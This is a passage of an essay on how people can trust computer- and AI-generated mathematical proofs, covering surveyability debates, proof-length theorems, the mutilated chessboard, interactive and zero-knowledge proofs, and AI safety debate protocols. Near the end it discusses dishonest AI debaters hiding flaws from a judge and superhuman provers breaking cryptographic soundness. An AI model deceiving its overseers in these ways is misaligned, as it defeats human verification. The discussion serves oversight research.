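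Shanker thought that a proof has to show the rule that connects its steps, and that Appel and Haken had only described what a computer did. Secco and Pereira answer that a description of an operation can also be a rule for carrying it out. The description of long division, for instance, fits on a page and is a rule for dividing any two numbers, even numbers too long for anyone to divide in a lifetime.

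Another problem with Tymoczko's argument is that "survey" sometimes means taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes means checking every step. Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if people can check each of its steps, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof isn't locally surveyable, but it is arguably globally surveyable, because a reader can follow its plan without checking any of the cases. The proof supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them. It then lists arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in any smallest map of this kind, and a computer confirms that a map containing any of them can't be the smallest. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map that needs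 five.

### Who has to follow a proof?

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof too complex for a particular reader to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. Teller argued that the same is true if a computer produces a proof that nobody can follow. People may reasonably worry that such a proof contains an error, but that worry is about its correctness and doesn't change what counts as a proof.

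This is a good answer to the question of what a proof is, but it doesn't explain how people can know they have one. The difficulty was serious in Tymoczko's time, because no computer had printed out the complete proof. A Lean proof reduces the difficulty because the whole derivation exists as a file. Anyone can open it and inspect any step, even if nobody can inspect them all.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, agreed that the computer's calculation was partly empirical but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a calculation, such as multiplying 3,607 by 3,803, has to believe that it contains no slips and that they have read the result correctly, whether they use a pencil or a machine. In the philosopher Kai-Yee Wong's summary, they concluded that if Tymoczko was right, typical mathematical proofs had been empirical all along. Appel remembered that at an early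 talk about the four-colour proof, listeners over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct.

The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that knowledge of the theorem was a posteriori, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. How people justify a belief is a separate question from how certain they can be of it. The evidence that the Sun will rise tomorrow is empirical, yet it is much better than a tired student's evidence for the last line of a long calculation. For someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system's proof, the degree of certainty matters more than whether the knowledge is a posteriori.

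### Memory, machines and testimony

Tyler Burge rejected the idea that relying on a machine makes knowledge empirical. His 1998 argument starts with memory. Someone working through a long proof remembers having proved a lemma, a smaller result needed along the way, and uses it. Their reason for believing the lemma is still its proof, which memory keeps available. They don't treat their brain as an instrument and infer from its good record that the lemma is probably true. If their memory fails, they lose their justification, but that justification never consisted of evidence about memory.

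Burge thought that a computer could play the same role. Appel and Haken knew what their program did with each case, because it did what they would have done by hand with enough time, so its output extended their own reasoning. Wong, who builds on Burge, says that experience can enable people to know something without justifying it. For example, someone reading a printed proof about prime numbers relies on their eyes, but the proof has no premise about eyesight.

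According to some philosophers, this argument applies to a proof checker whose method people understand. On this view, if such a checker accepts an AI system's proof, people can know the theorem a priori, even if they don't know how the system found the proof and could never read all of it. The argument doesn't apply to an answer that a language model gives without a proof, because nobody can say what mathematical procedure the model followed to reach it.

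One worry is how much of the checker people have to understand. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, point out that every checker runs on a compiler, an operating system and a processor that people can't fully audit. A defender of Burge could reply that nobody has to understand neurons before trusting their own memory. This reply answers the demand for a complete audit, but the machine could still have a flaw.

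Most people, including most mathematicians, will only know about the Riemann proof through testimony, which in philosophy means anything people learn by being told. Burge argued that people can trust testimony by default, because intelligible speech or writing is a sign of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and people can rely on rational sources to present the truth unless they have reason for doubt. He at first believed that testimony could give purely a priori knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he came to regard this as a large mistake, because a listener must first perceive the words, which makes the knowledge at least slightly empirical. Someone who reads on a screen that a checker found no errors would seem to have slightly empirical knowledge for the same reason.

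The argument for default trust is weaker when the source is an AI system, because a language model can write a fluent report of a proof even when it has no sound proof. Intelligible writing is therefore poorer evidence of a reliable source than it used to be. If the proof itself has been checked, readers don't have to trust the system's report.

Reports that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved can be traced to people who have read all the parts of the proof between them, while reports of the Riemann proof can be traced largely to checkers that found no error. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) asks what it would mean to say that a community knows something none of its members has read. If knowing a theorem only requires a good reason to believe it, the community can know it through the checker. If somebody must also be able to answer questions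 about the argument, nobody knows the theorem until people have studied the proof.

### Proofs as messages

Computer scientists were meanwhile arguing about machine-checked proofs. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) attacked the plan to prove formally that software works. The paper argued that people come to believe theorems through a social process. It described a proof as a message that a mathematician explains to colleagues, circulates as a draft and sends to a journal. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other work. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, and by 1979 mathematicians knew more than fifty. This activity gives people chances to find mistakes and makes them more confident when they find none.

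Formal verifications of programs are too long and tedious for anyone to treat this way. De Millo and his co-authors concluded that people could only believe them blindly or not at all, and that verification was therefore "bound to fail".

One of their examples now counts against this conclusion. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, which involved complicated calculations, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then found another proof that supported the American result. De Millo and colleagues use the story to argue that a proof by itself does little to raise confidence. But if both groups had been able to write their proofs formally, a sound checker would have rejected at least one of them.

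Mathematicians can also check the Riemann proof without reading it. They can run it through several independent kernels, look up the axioms it uses and examine the statement it proves. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, argues that machines are usually much harder to convince than a knowledgeable mathematician. He adds that some formal proofs are surveyable, since the designers of languages such as Isar meant people to read them. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*. He thought the paper contained excellent observations but attacked an unrealistic idea of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification held.

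Philosophers have objected that a social process is a poor guide to truth, because propaganda and prejudice can convince people too. According to an introduction to a reprint of their paper, De Millo and colleagues reply that mathematicians have developed checks that weed out bad proofs and involve very little arbitrariness. People trust Lean for a similar reason. Their confidence in it has grown as people used it, wrote rival kernels and reviewed its library. The social process still matters, but much of it now concerns the checker and the definitions, which thousands of proofs share.

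The 1979 paper's argument about reuse has held up better. In 1964 Paul Cohen used a technique called forcing to prove a theorem in set theory, and hardly anyone understood it. Other mathematicians connected forcing with familiar ideas in logic, generalized it and found new uses for it, until graduate students were studying it routinely. This work made people more confident in forcing and taught them how to use it, whereas a proof checker can provide the confidence without anyone learning the technique.

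### What people want besides the answer

In 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that would answer any mathematical question with "true" or "false". With such a machine, mathematicians could stop writing proofs if the only purpose of a proof were to find out whether a theorem is true. Rav thought they would then lose most of what they know, because the methods, constructions and connections between problems are in the proofs, and a theorem only summarizes the outcome. Enayat adds that mathematicians regularly look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes a proof that gave mathematicians new insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines that can represent maps.

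PYTHIAGORA might help people understand mathematics more than this suggests. A mathematician could drop a theorem's assumptions one at a time, ask whether the theorem still holds, and so learn which ones matter. Unlike PYTHIAGORA, current AI systems can also write the proof and propose other explanations of it. Rav's argument shows that people lose something if they take only the verdict from such a system, but they needn't lose it if they study the proof.

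William Thurston's 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, gives an example of what happens when proofs appear faster than people can absorb them. Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His papers relied on background that few readers had, and within a few years most other mathematicians had left the field. He came to think he should have done more to help others understand the subject. He also thought the four-colour controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

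*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Terence Tao has noticed a similar pattern with AI. Some results now come from people who prompted an AI system and can't answer questions about what it produced, and fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations follow. Like Thurston's story, this is one mathematician's observation rather than a measurement.

Other philosophers have tried to say what makes a proof explain its theorem. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that people can change the property and see how the result changes. For example, one proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction relies on prime factors. If the square root were *a*/*b*, then *a*² would equal 2*b*². The prime factors of *a*² include an even number of 2s, because every prime factor of *a*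 appears twice as often in *a*². The prime factors of 2*b*² include an odd number of 2s, because of the extra 2. The two sides therefore can't be equal, so no such fraction exists. The same argument works for 3, 5 and 7 if you count 3s, 5s or 7s. It also shows why 4 is different, since 4 contributes two 2s and leaves the count even.

Philip Kitcher thought that explanation comes from unification. An argument explains a fact, in his view, when it follows a pattern that also accounts for many other facts, so that people have fewer to accept separately. But having a computer check every case is also a pattern that proves many theorems, and it seems to explain few of them. E. R. Swart argued that if the four-colour proof doesn't explain its theorem, then no proof that works by checking every case explains its theorem, even when there are few enough cases for people to check in their heads. If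 Swart is right, neither the use of a computer nor the length of the four-colour proof is the reason it fails to explain the theorem.

Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician who also works on formal proof, suggests describing understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can, for example, fill in a missing step, pick out the main idea or adapt the argument to a related problem. Researchers can test for these abilities without having to define a feeling of insight.

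### Four senses of "understandable"

In these debates, people might mean at least four things when they call a proof understandable: every step can be checked, the whole proof can be surveyed, a key idea explains the result, or that idea can be reused on new problems. Each of these can hold without the next, as a single sum can show.

Suppose you add up the whole numbers from 1 to ten billion, one at a time. A person could check any step, since each is an ordinary addition. But at one addition per second the calculation would take more than 300 years, so no one could survey the whole. The same is true of the Riemann file, although its steps are harder.

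Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 takes only 99 steps. Anyone can write them on a few sheets of paper and see how they fit together, so this proof that the sum is 5,050 is surveyable. But it doesn't explain why the total is such a neat number. In July 2026 an AI system helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Chuma and colleagues note that a brief calculation confirms the counterexample, but Tao thought it looked like a "massive miracle" when presented this way.

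In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Park (2026) compares the long addition with a well-known shortcut. If you write the numbers from 1 to 100 in a row, and again backwards underneath, each of the hundred columns adds up to 101. The two rows together make 10,100, so one row makes half of that, 5,050. The answer makes sense once you see the key idea, which is that each step up in one row matches a step down in the other.

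Someone who understands this may still be stuck on the next problem. If they try the same trick on the squares, 1² + 2² + … + 100², the first column adds up to 10,001 and the second to 9,805, so the shortcut fails because the sums differ. It does work for any evenly spaced numbers, including the sum to ten billion, so reuse is a matter of degree. We would expect this on Steiner's account, because an explanation that depends on a property should carry over to anything else with that property.

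People can understand a proof in some of the four senses without understanding it in the others. They can grasp the plan of the four-colour proof without surveying its cases, and mathematicians often borrow a method from a long paper they haven't finished reading. A proof checker establishes only that the steps are valid. Someone who calls for AI systems to reason "understandably" could be asking for steps that can be checked this way, or for a key idea that people can use elsewhere, which is much more demanding.

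### Understanding as a by-product

When people had to read a proof to check it, they usually also learned something about how it worked. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that people can now, for the first time at scale, produce correct mathematics without the process that used to generate understanding. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, argue that a written proof used to be good evidence that its author understood it, but no longer is.

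Checking a proof has never guaranteed understanding it. The mathematicians who wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki warned that someone who has only verified each deduction in a proof hasn't understood it. But when people had to do the checking, at least one competent person had to spend days or months studying the argument. A kernel, the part of a proof assistant that checks each step, can finish in minutes without anyone having to study the proof.

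In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes this as part of a wider change. Solving problems, developing techniques and training students used to go together, so mathematicians could pursue one and expect progress on the others. When people use AI to push hard on one goal, the others can fall behind. Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can write readable accounts of them, and those accounts to accumulate faster than mathematicians can absorb them.

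Better writing may not be enough to fix this. Tao points out that human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. An AI system can polish a proof until the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, which may make it pleasant to read but difficult to learn from.

Some mathematicians are less worried. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers expect people to still understand proofs, but after they are found instead of before. The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, quoted by Chuma and colleagues, calls every AI-generated proof "an unsolved exposition problem", which also treats understanding as work that people can do later. But doing this work later changes people's reasons for doing it. Wanting to prove the Riemann hypothesis used to give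 mathematicians a reason to understand a great deal of mathematics. If an AI proved it, they would need another reason to spend months studying the proof.

Hadari and Koberda use Kitcher's description of mathematics to show how much work can remain after a proof is certified. Kitcher divided a mathematical practice into five components: its language, its accepted statements, its accepted ways of reasoning, the questions people think important, and their standards and aims. When the Lean community certified the Riemann proof, mathematicians gained a new accepted statement and a public reason for accepting it. Larger advances also change the language and the questions, as non-Euclidean geometry did when it changed what mathematicians meant by geometry. Hadari and Koberda add a sixth component, the community's cognitive and computing capacity. They allow that some ways of organizing ideas may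 be beyond a community's capacity, however long it works.

Yu and Jia propose a "human understandability" axiom, which requires every proof to have a version for each reader that fits the reader's limits on time and effort and changes the original meaning by no more than that reader tolerates. They acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure such a change in meaning. Without one, a sufficiently tolerant reader could accept a one-line summary of any proof.

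Yu and Jia suggest replacing the deeper parts of a long proof with cryptographic hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the hidden text. Readers could then confirm that the hidden text hasn't changed, but they would learn nothing about why it works. They also concede that some proofs may have no version that is both faithful and within human limits. Mathematics would then divide, they write, into a part that people can understand and a part that they can't.

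## Theorems on how long proofs can be and how little must be read to check them

Yu and Jia conceded that some proofs might have no version that people could read. This is certain for some theorems, because logicians have known since the 1930s that any useful formal system has short theorems with only enormous proofs. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have found ways to check a long proof while reading very little of it, or while learning nothing about it except that it exists.

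### No limit that a computer could calculate

Take a formal system T of the kind in Löb's theorem, with basic arithmetic and checkable proofs, and suppose that it is free of contradictions. Perhaps every theorem of T with *n* symbols has a proof of at most 2^*n* symbols, or at most some much larger number that depends on *n*. In fact, no function that a computer can calculate gives such a limit:

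1. Suppose there were one, *f*, so that every theorem with *n* symbols had a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols.
2. Given any statement with *n* symbols, a program could calculate *f*(*n*), write out every string of symbols up to that length, and check whether any of them proves the statement. There are finitely many strings, so the program would eventually finish.
3. If it found no proof, there would be none of any length. The program could therefore find out, for every statement, whether T proves it.
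4. Work by Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others in 1936 implies that no program can do this. So *f* doesn't exist.

Logicians have found specific examples, which this argument doesn't provide. One is the sentence "T has no proof of a contradiction with *n* or fewer symbols". Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, describes a result by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that T can't prove this sentence in fewer than about *n*^ε symbols, where ε is a fixed number above zero. If *n* is 10^(10^100), the sentence still fits on one line. But even if ε were one in a million, its shortest proof would have at least about 10^(10^94) symbols, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

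The proof uses another sentence, which amounts to "T has no proof of this sentence with fewer than *m* symbols". If T had such a proof, the sentence would be false, and checking the proof within T would give a proof that it is false. T would then be inconsistent. So the sentence is true, and its shortest proof has at least *m* symbols. The same argument can be carried out within T, given the assumption that T has no short proof of a contradiction. A short proof of that assumption would therefore lead to a short proof of the sentence, which is impossible.

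### Shorter proofs from new axioms

These long proofs become short if people also accept the axiom that T is free of contradictions. If T has no proof of a contradiction, it has none with *n* or fewer symbols, whatever *n* is.

Kurt Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936. First-order arithmetic is about whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic is also about sets of whole numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel's speed-up theorem is that, for any two consecutive levels and any computable function *f*, some theorem provable at both has a proof with *k* steps at the higher level but needs more than *f*(*k*) steps at the lower one.

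Gödel never published a proof of this theorem, and the proofs others later gave measured length in symbols instead of steps. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own version. It also showed that the gap can be unlimited: every theorem on a certain infinite list can be proved within one fixed number of steps at the higher level, but no fixed number is enough for all of them at the lower level.

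Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski found in 1971 that a single new axiom can have a similar effect. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) reports a machine-checked proof of this theorem. Let A be a statement that T can't prove, and let P be any other statement. With A added to T as an axiom, "A or P" has a very short proof. Without the axiom, T can prove "A or P" exactly when P follows from T together with "not A". Suppose a computable function limited how much longer T's own proofs could be. A program could then search all of T's proofs up to that limit and find out whether P follows from T and "not A". No program can do that for every P, because T together with "not A" is undecidable, so no such function exists.

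A reader might therefore be able to replace a huge proof with a short one by accepting a stronger axiom, but would then have to trust the axiom. No set of axioms makes every proof short, either. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) shows that for every theory S there is another theory that S can prove free of short contradictions only with proofs longer than any computable bound. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives reasons to expect something similar for systems that deal only with true-or-false variables, but this is still a conjecture.

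Logicians designed most of these hard statements to have long proofs, so the statements are poor evidence about proof lengths for the theorems mathematicians care about. The Riemann proof, for example, shrank by more than half within days.

### The mutilated chessboard

A domino puzzle shows more concretely how much a proof's length can depend on the ideas available. The philosopher Max Black posed it in 1946, according to *Tiling with Squares and Packing Dominos in Polynomial Time* (2020). Removing two diagonally opposite corners from an 8×8 chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each covers two neighbouring squares?

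31 dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A full board has 32 white and 32 black squares, and opposite corners have the same colour. If the missing corners are white, 30 white squares and 32 black ones remain. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 white squares, but there are only 30.

Someone who doesn't think of the colours could try to rule out every arrangement of dominoes, and this is roughly what many programs do. In 1964 John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, proposed the puzzle as a hard test for automated provers. Programmers usually give each possible domino position a variable that is true if a domino lies there. The mutilated 8×8 board has 108 such positions. The rules become short statements, called clauses, which require that at least one domino covers each square and that no two dominoes overlap. The clauses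 don't mention colour, and *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere) points out that a program would have to invent colours for itself.

Many SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make all the clauses true, rely on a rule called resolution. From "P or Q" and "not P, or R", resolution derives "Q or R". A resolution proof that the board has no covering applies this rule until it reaches a contradiction. Dantchev and Riis (2001) proved in *"Planar" tautologies, hard for Resolution* that every resolution proof for a 2*n*×2*n* board has size 2^Ω(*n*), which means at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* above zero when the board is large enough. Dantchev describes this bound as tight in *On Resolution Complexity of Matching Principles*, so the shortest resolution proofs grow exponentially with the side of the board.

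The argument treats a proof as a game between an Adversary, who claims to have a domino covering, and a Prover, who asks whether a domino lies in a particular position. The Prover may forget earlier answers, and wins when the remembered answers break a rule. A resolution proof gives the Prover a winning strategy that specifies the next move for each set of remembered answers.

The Adversary can always keep the contradiction inside a region that the Prover hasn't settled. This region starts as the whole board and shrinks gradually, so at some point it covers a moderate share of the board. Its border is then at least a fixed fraction of *n* squares long, and the Prover has to remember answers all along it. The Adversary also arranges different parts of the board at random. Any one such set of remembered answers is therefore exponentially unlikely to match the arrangement, so a strategy that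 always wins needs exponentially many sets.

The effect shows up on small boards. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that the solver Kissat produced a proof with more than 65 million clauses for a 20×20 board.

Heule and his co-authors found a way to a short proof without colours when they noticed some unusually short clauses in proofs written by one of their own programs. If two horizontal dominoes lie one above the other, they fill a 2×2 block, which two vertical dominoes would also fill. So if any covering exists, one exists without such a horizontal pair, and the proof can ignore every arrangement that contains one. A similar swap removes another pattern, which leaves few enough arrangements for an ordinary solver to handle. With this method, the proof for a 50×50 board took 91,665 steps. The researchers learned something new about the puzzle from proofs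 that weren't written for people to read.

Bryant and colleagues returned to the colouring argument, in a form that a program can use. They give each white square the number 1 and each black square the number 2. Every domino then covers a total of 3, so 31 dominoes cover 93, but the mutilated board adds up to 30 + 64 = 94. Their proofs go through the board column by column and track only the remainder after dividing by 3. To do this, they define new variables that don't appear in the original clauses, which plain resolution doesn't allow. They also prove repeated patterns once, as lemmas, and reuse them.

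For boards with sides of 380 or more, the resulting proof has fewer clauses than the description of the puzzle, but it is still slow to check. One of the checking tools needed more than 30,000 seconds for boards with sides over 420.

The new variables make an exponentially long proof short, as the concept of colour does for a person. But a program can still check proofs in a system that lets people introduce definitions, so the argument from undecidability applies there too, and some theorems have only enormous proofs, whatever definitions anyone adds.

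Even when a short proof exists, it may be hard to find. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could tell whether a statement has a proof of *n* symbols. If the time grew only like *n* or *n*², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. His question is closely related to the open problem of whether P equals NP, that is, whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. Buss proved that the time must grow at least in proportion to *n*, which does not rule out the growth rates Gödel hoped for.

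### Checking by asking questions

People who can't find a readable proof may still be able to check an unreadable one with little work. In an interactive proof, an idea from 1985, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover will almost certainly fail if the claim is false. The verifier asks random questions, so a cheating prover can't prepare for them.

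Suppose the claim is about the sum of *x* + *y* + *xy* over all four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the sum is 5. With a hundred variables there would be 2^100 values to add, and the following method avoids listing them.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 5 and sends a formula for the part of it that depends on *x*. Setting *y* to 0 gives *x* and setting it to 1 gives 2*x* + 1, so the formula is 3*x* + 1.
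2. The verifier puts 0 and 1 into this formula, gets 1 and 4, and confirms that they add up to 5.
3. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 7. The formula gives 22.
4. The verifier now checks the original expression with *x* = 7. It is 7 when *y* = 0 and 15 when *y* = 1, which also makes 22.

A prover who claimed the sum was 6 would need a false formula whose values at 0 and 1 added up to 6, such as 4*x* + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula can match the true one for at most one of the 101 numbers. At *x* = 7 the false formula gives 29, and the verifier catches the lie. With more variables, the verifier repeats steps 1 to 3 for each one and evaluates the original expression only at the end. A hundred variables take about a hundred rounds, and choosing from a larger range of numbers makes cheating less likely to succeed.

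Adi Shamir used this approach in 1992 to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a fast verifier can check in such a conversation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time. One example is working out who wins a board game on a large board when the number of moves is limited.

A prover that could play such a game perfectly could therefore convince people that White wins from some position. They would check the claim by doing some arithmetic with formulas and random numbers, without learning anything about why White's moves were good. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could build such a prover, which may need far more computing power than exists.

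### Reading a few symbols

Spot checks are almost useless for ordinary proofs. If one line of a 17-million-line proof is wrong, someone who reads ten lines at random has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which shows that proofs can be rewritten so that spot checks work.

The verifier reads a fixed number of symbols at random places in the rewritten proof, however long the proof is. It always accepts a correct proof. If the claim has no proof of the permitted length, the verifier rejects at least half the time, whatever text the prover supplies. Twenty independent checks bring the chance of accepting such a claim below one in a million.

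The rewriting works because it spreads every error across the text. In 2007 Irit Dinur gave a proof that does this in stages. It starts by turning the original proof into a puzzle with many small constraints, such as a map on which neighbouring regions need different colours. If the claim is false, every attempted solution breaks at least one constraint, but it might break only one in a million. Dinur's method then replaces this puzzle with a somewhat larger one in which any attempt breaks about twice as large a share of the constraints. After enough repetitions, every attempt breaks a substantial share, and a few random checks will probably find a broken constraint. A correct solution to the first puzzle leads to a correct solution to the last.

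In principle, a computer could rewrite the Riemann proof in this way, and a reader could then check it by reading a handful of symbols. The reader would still have to know the exact statement being proved, including its definitions, and would learn almost nothing about the argument from those symbols.

### Convincing someone who learns nothing else

Zero-knowledge proofs go further, because the verifier learns nothing at all except that the claim is true. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a well-known example in the 1980s. It uses a graph, whose lines are called edges. The prover claims to have coloured the points with three colours so that every edge joins two different colours. Each round has four steps:

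1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, for example by turning every red point blue, every blue point green and every green point red.
2. The prover writes each point's colour on a slip of paper and locks it in a box labelled with that point.
3. The verifier chooses an edge at random.
4. The prover unlocks the boxes for its two ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

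Suppose the graph has 100 edges and no valid colouring. Whatever the prover puts in the boxes, at least one edge fails the check, so the prover passes a round with probability at most 0.99. The chance of passing 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

In each round, the verifier sees only two different colours in a random order, which they could have produced alone by picking two different colours at random. They also can't piece the colouring together over many rounds, because the prover swaps the colours each time. Computer scientists call a proof zero knowledge if a simple program that doesn't know the secret can imitate everything the verifier sees.

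The example applies to proofs because computer scientists can translate the claim "this statement has a formal proof of at most *N* symbols" into a graph that has a valid three-colouring exactly when such a proof exists. Anyone who has the proof can work out the colouring. An AI system could therefore convince mathematicians that it had a formal proof of a theorem without giving them any hint of how the proof worked. They would have very good evidence that the theorem was true without understanding why. The graph for a long proof would be enormous, though, and the number of rounds grows with the number of edges.

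### What rests on unproved assumptions

The results so far about proof length, the chessboard, IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are unconditional, meaning that their proofs don't depend on any unproved claim about how hard a problem is. The colouring example is also unconditional if it uses real boxes. Over a computer network, the prover has to scramble each colour cryptographically instead, so that the verifier can't read it and the prover can't change it later. In the usual version, even a prover with unlimited computing power almost certainly can't change a colour, but the secrecy depends on assuming that the verifier can't undo the scrambling.

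Other proof systems depend on cryptography to stop the prover from cheating. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) distinguishes statistical soundness, which protects a verifier from provers with unlimited computing power, from computational soundness, which protects only against provers with realistic computing power. Very short cryptographic proofs with computational soundness are already widely used. They are riskier when the prover is a superhuman AI system, which might find a way to break the cryptographic assumption they rely on.

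Such assumptions can weaken. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic released papers on November 30, 2026, describing a faster quantum method for some of the mathematical problems behind two cryptographic standards. The method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

A month earlier, in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published algorithms that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about ordinary computation. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of clauses, each with at most three parts, can all be true at once. The hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that solving it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*, in the worst case. The new algorithms take 2^O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*) steps, and this exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. The difference is tiny in practice.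 Ignoring constants, and with logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still about two thirds of *n* when there are 2^100 variables.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, including three-colouring. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these results hold in a slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis from 1990. The older hypothesis still rules out any algorithm for three-colouring that takes about 2^(*n*^0.99) steps on a graph with *n* points. The paper also recovers a result about approximate solutions to 3-SAT. The proof uses Dinur's version of the PCP theorem, which does not depend on either hypothesis.

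The chessboard bound is safe for a different reason. It applies only to one restricted way of writing proofs, so an algorithm that works some other way can't contradict it. Nobody knows how to prove comparable limits for all algorithms. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) calls such limits "far beyond current techniques".

These hardness results are all about worst cases. Heule and colleagues note that SAT solvers routinely handle very large problems from industry, even though they fail on a puzzle that a person can settle with one observation. We therefore can't infer from a worst-case theorem whether the next proof from an AI system will be hard to shorten.

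### Debate between AI systems

AI safety researchers have tried to use these ideas for claims that people can't check directly. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Suppose one system claims that a million invoices add up to a certain total, and the other disagrees. The first gives a subtotal for each half, and the second picks the half whose subtotal it disputes. After about twenty splits, only one invoice is left, and the judge can look at it.

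Irving and his co-authors proved that a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between ideal debaters. Shamir's method for proving IP = PSPACE needs only one prover, but Chen and colleagues explain that researchers didn't use it because it has to turn the whole problem into formulas, and nobody has a formula for human judgement. A debate can include steps such as "would a lawyer accept this clause?", because the judge can ask a lawyer.

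The original theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) designs debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even if its opponent has no limit, but the method applies to a smaller class of problems. A dishonest debater might still hide a flaw so well in a long argument that the honest one knows something is wrong but can't show where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has one debater break a claim into smaller claims while the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Under certain assumptions about how stable the argument is, the honest debater then needs about as much computing power as its opponent.

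These theorems assume a judge who applies a fixed rule correctly, so they don't cover a real judge who gets tired or prefers the more confident speaker. Chen and colleagues also doubt that developers can count on two equally capable debaters, one of whom is truthful. Their own method uses a single prover. It works if the final answer would stay the same when a small share of the human judgements changed, or if the source of the answers has a suitably simple mathematical form. If the answer survives changes to 1 percent of the judgements, the number of judgements the verifier has to check needn't grow with the length of the task.

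Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that no single-prover method can handle every task that relies on outside answers. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier may have to check them all. A legal contract, one of the examples in *How to Avoid Debate*, can be like this because one bad clause may ruin it. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but in a contract with a thousand clauses, all the answers about one clause make up only a thousandth of the total. A dishonest prover could lie about every one of them and stay within the 1 percent.

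## Computer proofs from 1976 to 2025 and whether understanding followed

Mathematicians have had years or decades to work on older computer proofs, so these proofs can show what happens to a long proof over time. The four-colour proof was fifty years old in 2026, the year of the Riemann proof.

### The four-colour theorem

Robin Thomas, in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, traces the problem to 1852, when Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough for a map of the English counties. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. Every correct proof since has still used Kempe's main idea, according to *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026).

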